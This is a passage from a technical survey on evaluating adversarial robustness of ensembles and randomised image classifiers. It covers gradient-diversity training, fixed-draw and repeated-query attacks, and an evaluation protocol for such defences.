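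1. The attack succeeds on a model only if the loss for the wrong label ends up below the loss for the correct one.
2. A perturbation of length ε can lower the loss for the wrong label by at most εB + βε²/2.
3. It can raise the loss for the correct label by at most εB cos a + βε²/2, where a is the angle between the perturbation and the model's gradient (taken as acute, the worst case).
4. The perturbation cannot point along both gradients unless they are parallel. The best compromise lies halfway between them and has a cosine of √((1 + S)/2) with each, so for at least one model cos a is no larger than that.
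5. For the attack to succeed on that model too, its loss on the clean image must already have been at least D. By Markov's inequality, the share of images with a loss that high is at most ξ/D. Adding the shares for the two models gives the bound.

Even with orthogonal gradients, the compromise in step 4 keeps 71% of the effect on each model. The argument applies however the attacker found the perturbation, so it also covers one built on both models jointly.

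Curvature enters in steps 2 and 3, and can affect the bound far more than the angle between gradients. With ℓ_min = 4, B = 2, ε = 0.5, β = 2 and an average loss of 0.1 for each model, going from parallel to orthogonal gradients lowers the bound only from 13% to 11%. If the gradients stay orthogonal but β rises to 8, the bound is 68%. At β = 10, D is negative and the theorem guarantees no protection, because the gradients can turn towards each other before the perturbation reaches its full length.

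These numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates for real networks. A network with ordinary ReLUs has gradients that jump, so it has no finite β. A single image on which a model already favours the wrong label can make ℓ_min too small for D to be positive.

*TRS* penalises the absolute cosine between members' gradients and adds the neighbourhood penalty on gradient length mentioned earlier, which uses PGD to find the worst point near each image. The length penalty lowers B directly and should also lower β, but it makes each member harder to fool too, so the results do not isolate the effect of curvature. Both penalties contributed in the experiments, the length penalty slightly more. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.02, the *TRS* ensemble had 15.1% accuracy under 50-step PGD, compared with 10.5% for *DVERGE*.

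Smoothness can also increase transfer. *TRS* proves a lower bound on transfer, under which smooth models with closely aligned gradients must share many adversarial examples. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports that, in practice, lowering the Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast a network's output can change with its input, made each member more robust but made the members more alike, so more perturbations transferred. Making corresponding layers of different members orthogonal to one another counteracted this, reducing transfer and improving black-box robustness.

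### Ensemble training and transfer attacks since 2025

Newer work puts adversarial training first and uses the differences between members to improve it. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Peers*, train three members and look for images on which two of them disagree, since the third then has the deciding vote. When training member a, they scale part of the loss for each image by

exp(μ|h_b − h_c|)

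where h_b and h_c are the probabilities that the other two members give the correct label, and μ sets how strongly disagreement counts. The scaled part penalises changes in member a's output between the clean image and the attacked one.

They compared their method with the older ones on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at ε = 0.031, using adversarial training throughout:

| Method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
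|---|---|---|
| Kariyappa and Qureshi | 79.64% | 34.70% |
| Pang and colleagues | 84.19% | 36.05% |
| *TRS* | 80.38% | 39.06% |
| *DVERGE* | 85.38% | 44.27% |
| Li and colleagues | 85.74% | 51.75% |

The method that only misaligns gradients came last. Adding Li and colleagues' loss to it raised its robust accuracy to 44.15%, so the cosine penalty left a lot of room for improvement. Adversarial training probably accounts for most of the robustness in the table, since several of these methods had little or none without it. Even the best result is more than 20 percentage points below the leading single networks, which are much larger and train on far more images.

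Attackers have become better at finding directions that work on many models. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review of transfer attacks, describes a recent method that looks for perturbations near which the optima of different models lie close together.

### What carries over to randomised networks

Low transfer is a stronger defence for a randomised network than for a fixed ensemble. A perturbation against a randomised network has to transfer to sample models the attacker has not seen, whereas a white-box attacker sees every member of a fixed ensemble and can differentiate their average prediction exactly.

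The number of models also changes the geometry in step 4 of the *TRS* argument. For N models whose gradients all have a cosine of S with one another, the best compromise has a cosine of

√((1 + (N − 1)S)/N)

with each. For orthogonal gradients this is the earlier 1/√N, which falls to 0.14 with 50 models. As N grows, the formula approaches √S, the same ceiling that limits EOT. Scattering the gradients therefore does little for a pair of models but can do a great deal for a network that never reuses a draw, although the attacker only has to fool most of the models, not all of them.

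The warning about curvature also applies to randomised networks, because each sample model has its own curved loss surface. As in fixed ensembles, the individual models also need to be robust. Scattering their gradients added little to Random Self-Ensemble, which had no adversarial training, just as a cosine penalty did little for fixed ensembles under white-box attack.

Not every method for training fixed ensembles carries over to randomised networks. *DVERGE* can steer each member of a fixed ensemble towards different features because the members have separate weights. The sample models of an Adv-BNN share one set of means and spreads, and the same draw never recurs in training. *DVERGE* would have to find fragile features with one draw and train another to ignore them. Because the draws share parameters, this might remove the features from the whole network, much as adversarial training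 does. Penalties that treat all draws alike, such as the mean cosine or the determinant, work without changes.

The neighbourhood penalty from *TRS* is easier to adapt. For each training image, a designer could search the surrounding region for the point where the sampled gradients are longest on average, then penalise both their lengths and their alignment there. GradDiv compares only the gradients' directions, and only at one point per image. This change would address both limitations, but it would add another inner search to every training step.

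## Judging whether the robustness is real

A randomised network can stay accurate under attack because no single perturbation fools most of its draws, or because the attack failed to find one that does. If such a perturbation exists, a stronger attack may find it and make the network inaccurate. Evaluators usually check for a weak attack using the five warning signs that Athalye and colleagues listed in 2018. A defence whose gradients vary widely between draws can show none of these signs and still appear robust only because the attacker averaged gradients over too few draws.

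### The five warning signs in three defences

| Warning sign | GradDiv | *DRIFT* | DIGN |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step does more damage than many | No for EOT-PGD, yes for some other attacks | No one-step result | No one-step result |
| A black-box attack beats a white-box attack | No | No Square result from an attacker who knew of the filters | Yes |
| An unlimited attack leaves some accuracy | Accuracy falls steeply, but not to zero at the largest tabulated budgets | Largest adaptive budget was 8/255 | Only one ℓ∞ budget tested |
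| Random sampling finds errors that the attack missed | No | No result | No result |
| A larger budget does no more damage | No | No | Only one ℓ∞ budget tested |

Lee and colleagues reported none of the signs for GradDiv, but whether the first sign appears depends on the attack. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, accuracy was 63.26% after one averaged gradient step and 45.88% after 50 steps of EOT-PGD, so the iterative attack was stronger, as it should be. But that single step also lowered accuracy more than either version of APGD with averaged gradients. When the attacker used one fixed sample model throughout, accuracy was 71.30% after one step and 75.72% after 50, probably because the extra steps fitted the perturbation to quirks of a model that took no part in the final prediction.

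For the fourth sign, they tried 100,000 random perturbations on images that had survived EOT-PGD and found no errors. This is a weak check in high dimensions, because a random perturbation of a CIFAR-10 image typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.018 with any given direction, and the best of 100,000 would reach only about 0.08.

DIGN clearly shows the second sign. Square, which uses only the output scores, left 75.69% accuracy, whereas PGD with exact gradients left 79.57%. Ye and colleagues point out that the Square result is close to the AutoAttack result of 76.11%, and count this in the defence's favour. But PGD is the fairer comparison, because they scored both PGD and Square by averaging accuracy over 16 new draws, while for AutoAttack they used the library's running record of which images had survived.

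Square also used far more computation than PGD. Its 5,000 queries, each averaged over 20 draws, amount to 100,000 passes through the network per image, compared with 400 gradients for PGD. The extra computation can't fully explain the difference, because the attack that switched off the noise computed only 20 gradients per image and still reduced accuracy to 75.81%. Lee and colleagues had earlier suspected that another randomised defence, WCA-Net, masked its gradients, because Square did more damage to it than PGD did.

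*DRIFT* reports Square only for an attacker who doesn't know about the filters, so that result can't settle the second sign. For its transfer matrix, which is more informative, *DRIFT* ran PGD against each of the four filters and measured accuracy on the other three. On Inception-v3, another convolutional network, accuracy on the other three was 58.83%, 47.17% and 43.67% under perturbations made for the first filter. If PGD fooled the first filter on every image, average accuracy over four equally likely filters would be 37.4%, lower than the 50.40% under the main test, EOT-PGD with K = 5.

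The simpler attack on one filter would beat the main test unless that filter kept more than about 52% accuracy against its own exact gradient. *DRIFT* leaves the diagonal of the matrix blank, so the published results don't show whether it did. The same calculation gives accuracies as low as 43.9% on ResNet-v2 and 41.3% on DeiT-S, a vision transformer, compared with 53.78% and 48.15% in the main test.

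### How a defence can pass with a small K

Suppose a CIFAR-10 network averages many random draws per prediction, and its loss gradients have unit length and a mean cosine of 0.00095 between draws, the value for DIGN without its filter. Suppose also that a perturbation of length 0.04 would cause an error if it followed each draw's own gradient. At 8/255, the attacker's perturbation can have a length of 1.74, so a single perturbation shared by all draws needs an average cosine of 0.04/1.74, or 0.023, with their gradients.

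If the gradients change little during the attack, 20 steps with K = 20 work roughly like one average over 400 draws and reach a cosine of 0.016. The attack fails, but none of the five signs appears:

- One step reaches a cosine of only 0.004, so many steps work better.
- A black-box attacker has to estimate the same weak direction from noisy scores, which is harder.
- Doubling the budget halves the required cosine to about 0.012, so larger budgets do cause errors, and an unlimited attack succeeds.
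- Random perturbations have almost no average effect over the draws.

With K = 100, the same 20 steps reach a cosine of 0.025 and the attack succeeds. The result depended on K, which none of the five signs tests directly. In a real case, GradDiv lost almost all of its lead over Adv-BNN on CIFAR-10 by K = 20, although its developers had found none of the signs.

*DRIFT* adds two checks for masked gradients, but neither can detect this problem. One compares the computed gradient with the measured change in loss along random unit directions. The median gradient length was 1.67, and the median discrepancy was between 0.005 and 0.008 for the three step sizes tested. *DRIFT* treats these discrepancies as small, but for a gradient of that length in a 224 × 224 colour image, the slope along a random direction is typically only about 0.004. The discrepancies were therefore as large as the slopes being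 checked. The computed gradient used the identity in place of the filters' derivatives, which may explain the mismatch.

The other check is a plot of the loss surface, which looks smooth and almost flat. The plot extends only 3/255, or 0.012, from the image along each of two unit directions, while an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 allows perturbations with a Euclidean length of up to 6.1. Each point averages the loss over 128 draws, so the plot shows the expected loss, not how much the gradients differ between draws.

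### Fixing the draw

An evaluator can measure the effect of the randomness by letting the attacker use the same random draw that the defence will use to classify the image. In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Liu Yuezhang and Xue-Xin Wei did this for diffusion purification, which adds noise to an image, removes it step by step with a generative model, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier.

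Both the added noise and the removal steps are random, so Yuezhang and Wei computed a separate random seed for each step from a base seed, the image batch and the step number. Every pass of the same image then used the same sequence of noise, with different noise at each step.

The attacks on CIFAR-10 used exact gradients on 1,000 images at 8/255. The attacks on ImageNet used BPDA on 200 images at 4/255, because computing exact gradients took too long. All attacks ran for 40 steps.

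| Draws used by the attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 86.0% | 67.2% |
| One fixed draw, tested on a different fixed draw | 77.4% | 66.3% |
| New random values at every step | 71.9% | 63.7% |
| Average of 15 draws per step | 59.3% | 59.0% |
| One fixed draw, tested on the same draw | 23.7% | 29.5% |

On CIFAR-10, an attacker who knew the draw lowered accuracy by 35.6 points more than one who averaged over 15 draws. Perturbations built for two different draws had a correlation of only 0.08, and the perturbation from the averaged attack had a correlation of 0.17 with one built for a known draw. If 0.08 stands in for c, the earlier formula predicts 0.22 for 15 draws and a ceiling of 0.29. This is only a rough guide, because the formula describes gradients at a single point rather than finished perturbations, but it suggests that averaging more draws would close only part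 of the gap.

The averaged attack could also have been improved without more draws. Its perturbations had an average ℓ2 length of 1.19, while the budget allows 1.74 and uniform random noise within the budget has a length of 1.00. Each step was about a thirtieth of the budget, so a pixel starting from its original value needed 30 more steps in one direction than in the other to reach the limit. Steps that small work better when the gradient is steady than when it keeps changing sign. Two other groups cited by Yuezhang and Wei estimated the robust accuracy of diffusion purification on CIFAR-10 at about 46%, though differences between the systems may account for some of the gap between that figure and 59.3%.

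The 23.7% robust accuracy that remains when the attacker knows the random draw needs another explanation, since the classifier on its own has almost none. Purification moved the attacked image further from the original, increasing the ℓ2 distance between them from 1.08 to 3.64. But with the noise fixed, it moved nearby images closer together, shrinking a neighbourhood of radius 1.00 to 0.24. An attacker's change to the input is therefore much smaller by the time it reaches the classifier.

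Yuezhang and Wei used this shrinkage, together with the distances at which the classifier fails, to predict fixed-draw accuracy for three versions of the purifier. They predicted 26.0%, 40.9% and 10.6%, and measured 23.7%, 34.9% and 10.9%. This supports the view that part of the robustness doesn't depend on hiding the draw.

No comparable test exists for GradDiv on CIFAR-10. The 75.72% figure under PGD is a transfer result, because the attack used one fixed sample model and the network made its predictions with other draws. For *DRIFT*, the diagonal entries, which would give the fixed-draw accuracies, are missing. The closest figure for DIGN is the 37.38% accuracy that its unfiltered version kept when Ye and colleagues removed the noise.

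### The spherical-cap model

Yuezhang and Wei explain the effect of a mismatched draw with a simple geometric model. Fix one draw, and let u be the direction of the most damaging perturbation for it. The model assumes that moving at right angles to u barely changes the class scores, and that moving along u crosses the decision boundary once, at a distance γ. A perturbation with ℓ2 length ε and cosine ρ with u then causes an error exactly when

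ρε > γ

The directions that satisfy this condition form a cap on a sphere, centred on u. If γ is 0.25 and the perturbation has length 1.74, the attacker needs a direction whose cosine with u is above 0.144. A cosine of 0.17 would be enough, but 0.08 would not.

They tested the model on an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier with no randomness. For each of 1,000 images, they began with a random perturbation and gradually mixed in the adversarial one, keeping the length constant. Averaged over 100 random starting directions, accuracy typically fell from 75% to 25% over about a ninth of the mixing range. A cap with a clear edge would produce such a sharp drop. The drop was more gradual for images already close to the boundary.

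The evidence for purification itself is weaker. Accuracy fell as the correlation with the known-draw perturbation rose, but every attack made without knowing the draw had a correlation below 0.2. The only other data point was the known-draw attack, whose correlation with itself is 1 by definition. Yuezhang and Wei also found that attacks exploit the decision boundary's curvature, which the model leaves out.

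In the model, two perturbations can also have a low correlation and still transfer. A cap has room for about (ε/γ)² directions at right angles to one another, or 48 in the example above. Perturbations along any two of these directions would have zero correlation, but both would fool the same draw. An evaluator therefore has to measure the other draw's accuracy on the perturbed inputs as well as the angle between the perturbations.

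### Masking or a legitimate secret

Yuezhang and Wei regard the extra accuracy under an unknown draw as gradient masking, and count only accuracy under a fixed draw as genuine robustness. Others treat the unknown draw as part of the defence. Ye and colleagues give the attacker all the weights and the noise distribution, but not the noise the network will draw after receiving the image. Dbouk and Shanbhag's *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) likewise defines adversarial risk by having the attacker choose one perturbation before the network picks a classifier.

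The two positions correspond to different quantities. Let r be the random draw, and let the error be 1 if the prediction is wrong and 0 otherwise:

- draw known: average over r of [ max over δ of error(x + δ, r) ]
- draw secret: max over δ of [ average over r of error(x + δ, r) ]

The error is always at least as large when the attacker knows the draw as when they don't. Suppose a network picks one of four classifiers with equal probability, and an attacker can fool each one, but only with a perturbation that fails on the other three. The error is then 100% if the attacker knows the choice and 25% if not. A longer search cannot raise the 25%, because no perturbation fools more than one classifier. It would be wrong to attribute the 75% accuracy to gradient masking if the attacker gets only one attempt and cannot learn the draw.

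The case for calling it masking is stronger when the evidence comes from EOT with a limited K. The gap between EOT accuracy and fixed-draw accuracy has two parts:

A_EOT − A_fixed = (A_EOT − A_secret) + (A_secret − A_fixed)

A_secret is the accuracy against the best possible shared perturbation, which nobody knows for a large network. The first bracket measures the effect of the attack's failure to find that perturbation, and the second measures the real benefit of secrecy. If the known-draw attack on CIFAR-10 found nearly every error, the purifier's A_secret lies between 23.7% and 59.3%. Stronger shared attacks can lower the top of that range, but fixing the draw can't, because it gives the attacker information that the secret-draw setting withholds.

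The choice between the two figures also depends on whether the random draws will stay secret. The draws could leak through a predictable random number generator, a logged seed or a copy of the device's internal state. Fixed-draw accuracy estimates how much robustness would remain after such a leak. It also takes little computation to measure, because the attack is ordinary PGD. Deployments differ in how well they protect the draws, so evaluators should report both figures.

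### Limits of random preprocessing

In 2022, Gao and colleagues found that many random preprocessing defences could not withstand even standard PGD. They also described a more basic problem. Designers usually train the classifier on randomly transformed images so that it stays accurate on them. As the classifier learns to give the same answer whichever transformation is applied, it also tends to respond to a perturbation in the same way each time, so the randomness gives less protection. Training less on the transformations would preserve more of the protection but reduce accuracy on clean images.

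GradDiv and DIGN are meant to avoid this trade-off by making the predictions agree while the gradients differ. This is mathematically possible at a single point, since two functions can have equal values and different slopes. It is harder over a neighbourhood, because predictions that agree everywhere in a region must also have the same slopes there. Ye and colleagues say that DIGN combines consistent predictions with diverging gradients. An attack with a K near 1,050 would show whether this divergence persists over the distances an attacker can move.

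### What exact evaluation of randomised ensembles found

A randomised ensemble keeps a small pool of complete classifiers and picks one for each prediction. Dbouk and Shanbhag studied when this helps. Let η₁ and η₂ be the error rates of two classifiers when an attacker targets each separately. Let q be the share of images on which the attacker can fool either one, but no single perturbation fools both. Choosing between them with equal probability gives an error rate of

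½(η₁ + η₂ − q)

The subtraction is there because the attacker has to give up on fooling one of the two classifiers on those images. Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that randomising beats using the better classifier alone exactly when q > |η₁ − η₂|. With error rates of 50% and 54% and q = 10%, the mixture has an error rate of 47%. If the second classifier's error rate were 65%, using the first alone would be better.

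An earlier randomised ensemble by Pinot and colleagues lacked this kind of balance. It used a fairly robust classifier 90% of the time and, for the other 10%, one that an attacker could always fool. According to the theorem, if only one choice of probabilities is best for two classifiers, it must either weight them equally or always use the same one. Dbouk and Shanbhag had already broken this defence in 2022 with ARC, an attack designed for randomised ensembles.

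If ηₖ is the kth-lowest error rate in a pool of M classifiers, the randomised ensemble's error rate is provably no lower than the smallest value of ηₖ/k. Randomising over M equally vulnerable classifiers can therefore divide the error rate by M at best. The randomised ensemble also can't have a higher error rate than its worst member, a guarantee that averaging the members' scores does not provide.

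The gains in practice were much smaller than the theoretical limit. Dbouk and Shanbhag trained ensembles with BARRE, which adds classifiers one at a time and trains each new one on attacks against the current pool. They tested every attacked image on every member, so they knew the exact average accuracy for each perturbation. These are the results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Network | One adversarially trained classifier | Randomised, members trained independently | Randomised, trained with BARRE |
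|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, 5 members | 41.99% | 45.77% | 47.35% |
| MobileNetV1, 5 members | 46.22% | 49.57% | 49.91% |
| ResNet-18, 4 members | 48.72% | 51.43% | 52.13% |

Randomising added 3 to 6 points, mostly from training several classifiers from different starting weights. Four ResNet-18 classifiers with error rates near 50% could in theory reach a randomised error rate of about 13%, but the measured rate was 48%. The main practical benefit was less computation per prediction. A deterministic ensemble of four ResNet-18 classifiers had 52.15% robust accuracy, almost the same as BARRE, but needed four times as much computation.

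These gains make DIGN's 29-point improvement over its base network look doubtful. Secrecy added only a few points where evaluators could average over the whole pool exactly. The comparison doesn't refute that improvement, because DIGN has an unlimited supply of draws and much more scattered gradients.

### Repeated queries

Accuracy per draw also understates the risk if an attacker can submit the same image more than once. An image that the network gets wrong on 30% of draws has a 97% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of causing at least one error in ten attempts.

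The effect of repeated submissions on accuracy depends on how the errors are distributed across images. Suppose two networks each have 70% accuracy per draw. One always gets the same 30% of images wrong, while the other gets every image wrong on 30% of draws. After ten submissions of each image, the first network has made no errors on 70% of the images, and the second on only 2.8%. Papers usually report the average over images and draws, which is 70% for both networks.

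Diversifying the gradients may make the second pattern more likely, because the same perturbation then tends to fool some draws but not others. DIGN is particularly exposed because it uses a single draw for each answer. Ye and colleagues tested each attacked image on 16 draws, so counting the images classified correctly on all 16 would measure robustness to repeated queries without running another attack.

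Averaging draws within each prediction reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If each draw is wrong 30% of the time, a majority vote over 20 independent draws is wrong about 1.7% of the time. An attacker then has a 16% chance of getting at least one error in 10 attempts, and an 82% chance in 100. The network could instead derive its random values from the image and a secret key, so that an identical image always gets the same answer. The attacker could still get a new draw by changing one pixel slightly.

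How much this matters depends on the use. A single error may let a prohibited image past an upload filter, while a system that combines many camera frames before acting is less sensitive to an occasional mistake. Limiting the number of submissions can also help. The evaluator should state how many attempts the attacker gets.

### An evaluation protocol

1. **Measure the scatter.** Follow the earlier measuring protocol to get c and V/‖m‖² at clean images and at images from several stages of an attack. If c is much higher at the attacked images, the clean-image value overstates how many draws the attacker needs.

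2. **Increase K.** Run EOT-PGD with K = 1, 5, 10, 20 and then successive doublings towards 1/c. Stop earlier only if accuracy has levelled off over at least two doublings, with enough steps at each K. A level curve isn't sufficient by itself. DIGN's filtered version had a nearly level one, but Square still found more errors than PGD.

3. **Tune the steps and the loss.** Try several step sizes at each K, including a schedule that starts with large steps and ends with small ones. Record the length of the final perturbations, since unused budget may mean that the steps were too small. Compare the average loss with the loss of the averaged prediction. Choose between candidate perturbations using one common set of draws, then score the chosen one on new draws, so that a lucky draw doesn't decide the result.

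4. **Average small pools exactly.** If the network chooses from a few fixed models, compute every model's gradient and weight it by the probability of that model. Attack individual models and subsets too. Test each perturbed image on every member to get its exact expected accuracy.

5. **Add attacks that don't use the network's gradients.** Run Square with increasing numbers of draws per query and a large enough query limit to benefit from them. Also transfer perturbations from ordinary classifiers and from the same network without its random component. For each image, keep the perturbation that fools the most draws, whichever attack produced it.

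6. **Report fixed-draw accuracy.** Give PGD the exact random values that the network will use, and repeat the test with several draws. Leave the noise on. Report this figure beside the secret-draw accuracy.

7. **Report repeated-query accuracy.** Classify each final image with at least 100 new draws of the complete prediction procedure, including any averaging. If k of N predictions are wrong, estimate the chance of q correct answers in a row as C(N − k, q)/C(N, q), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Average this over the images for q = 1, 10 and 100. Raising the observed accuracy of each image to the power q would give too high an estimate on average. Repeat the calculation on clean images, since an attacker can resubmit those as well.
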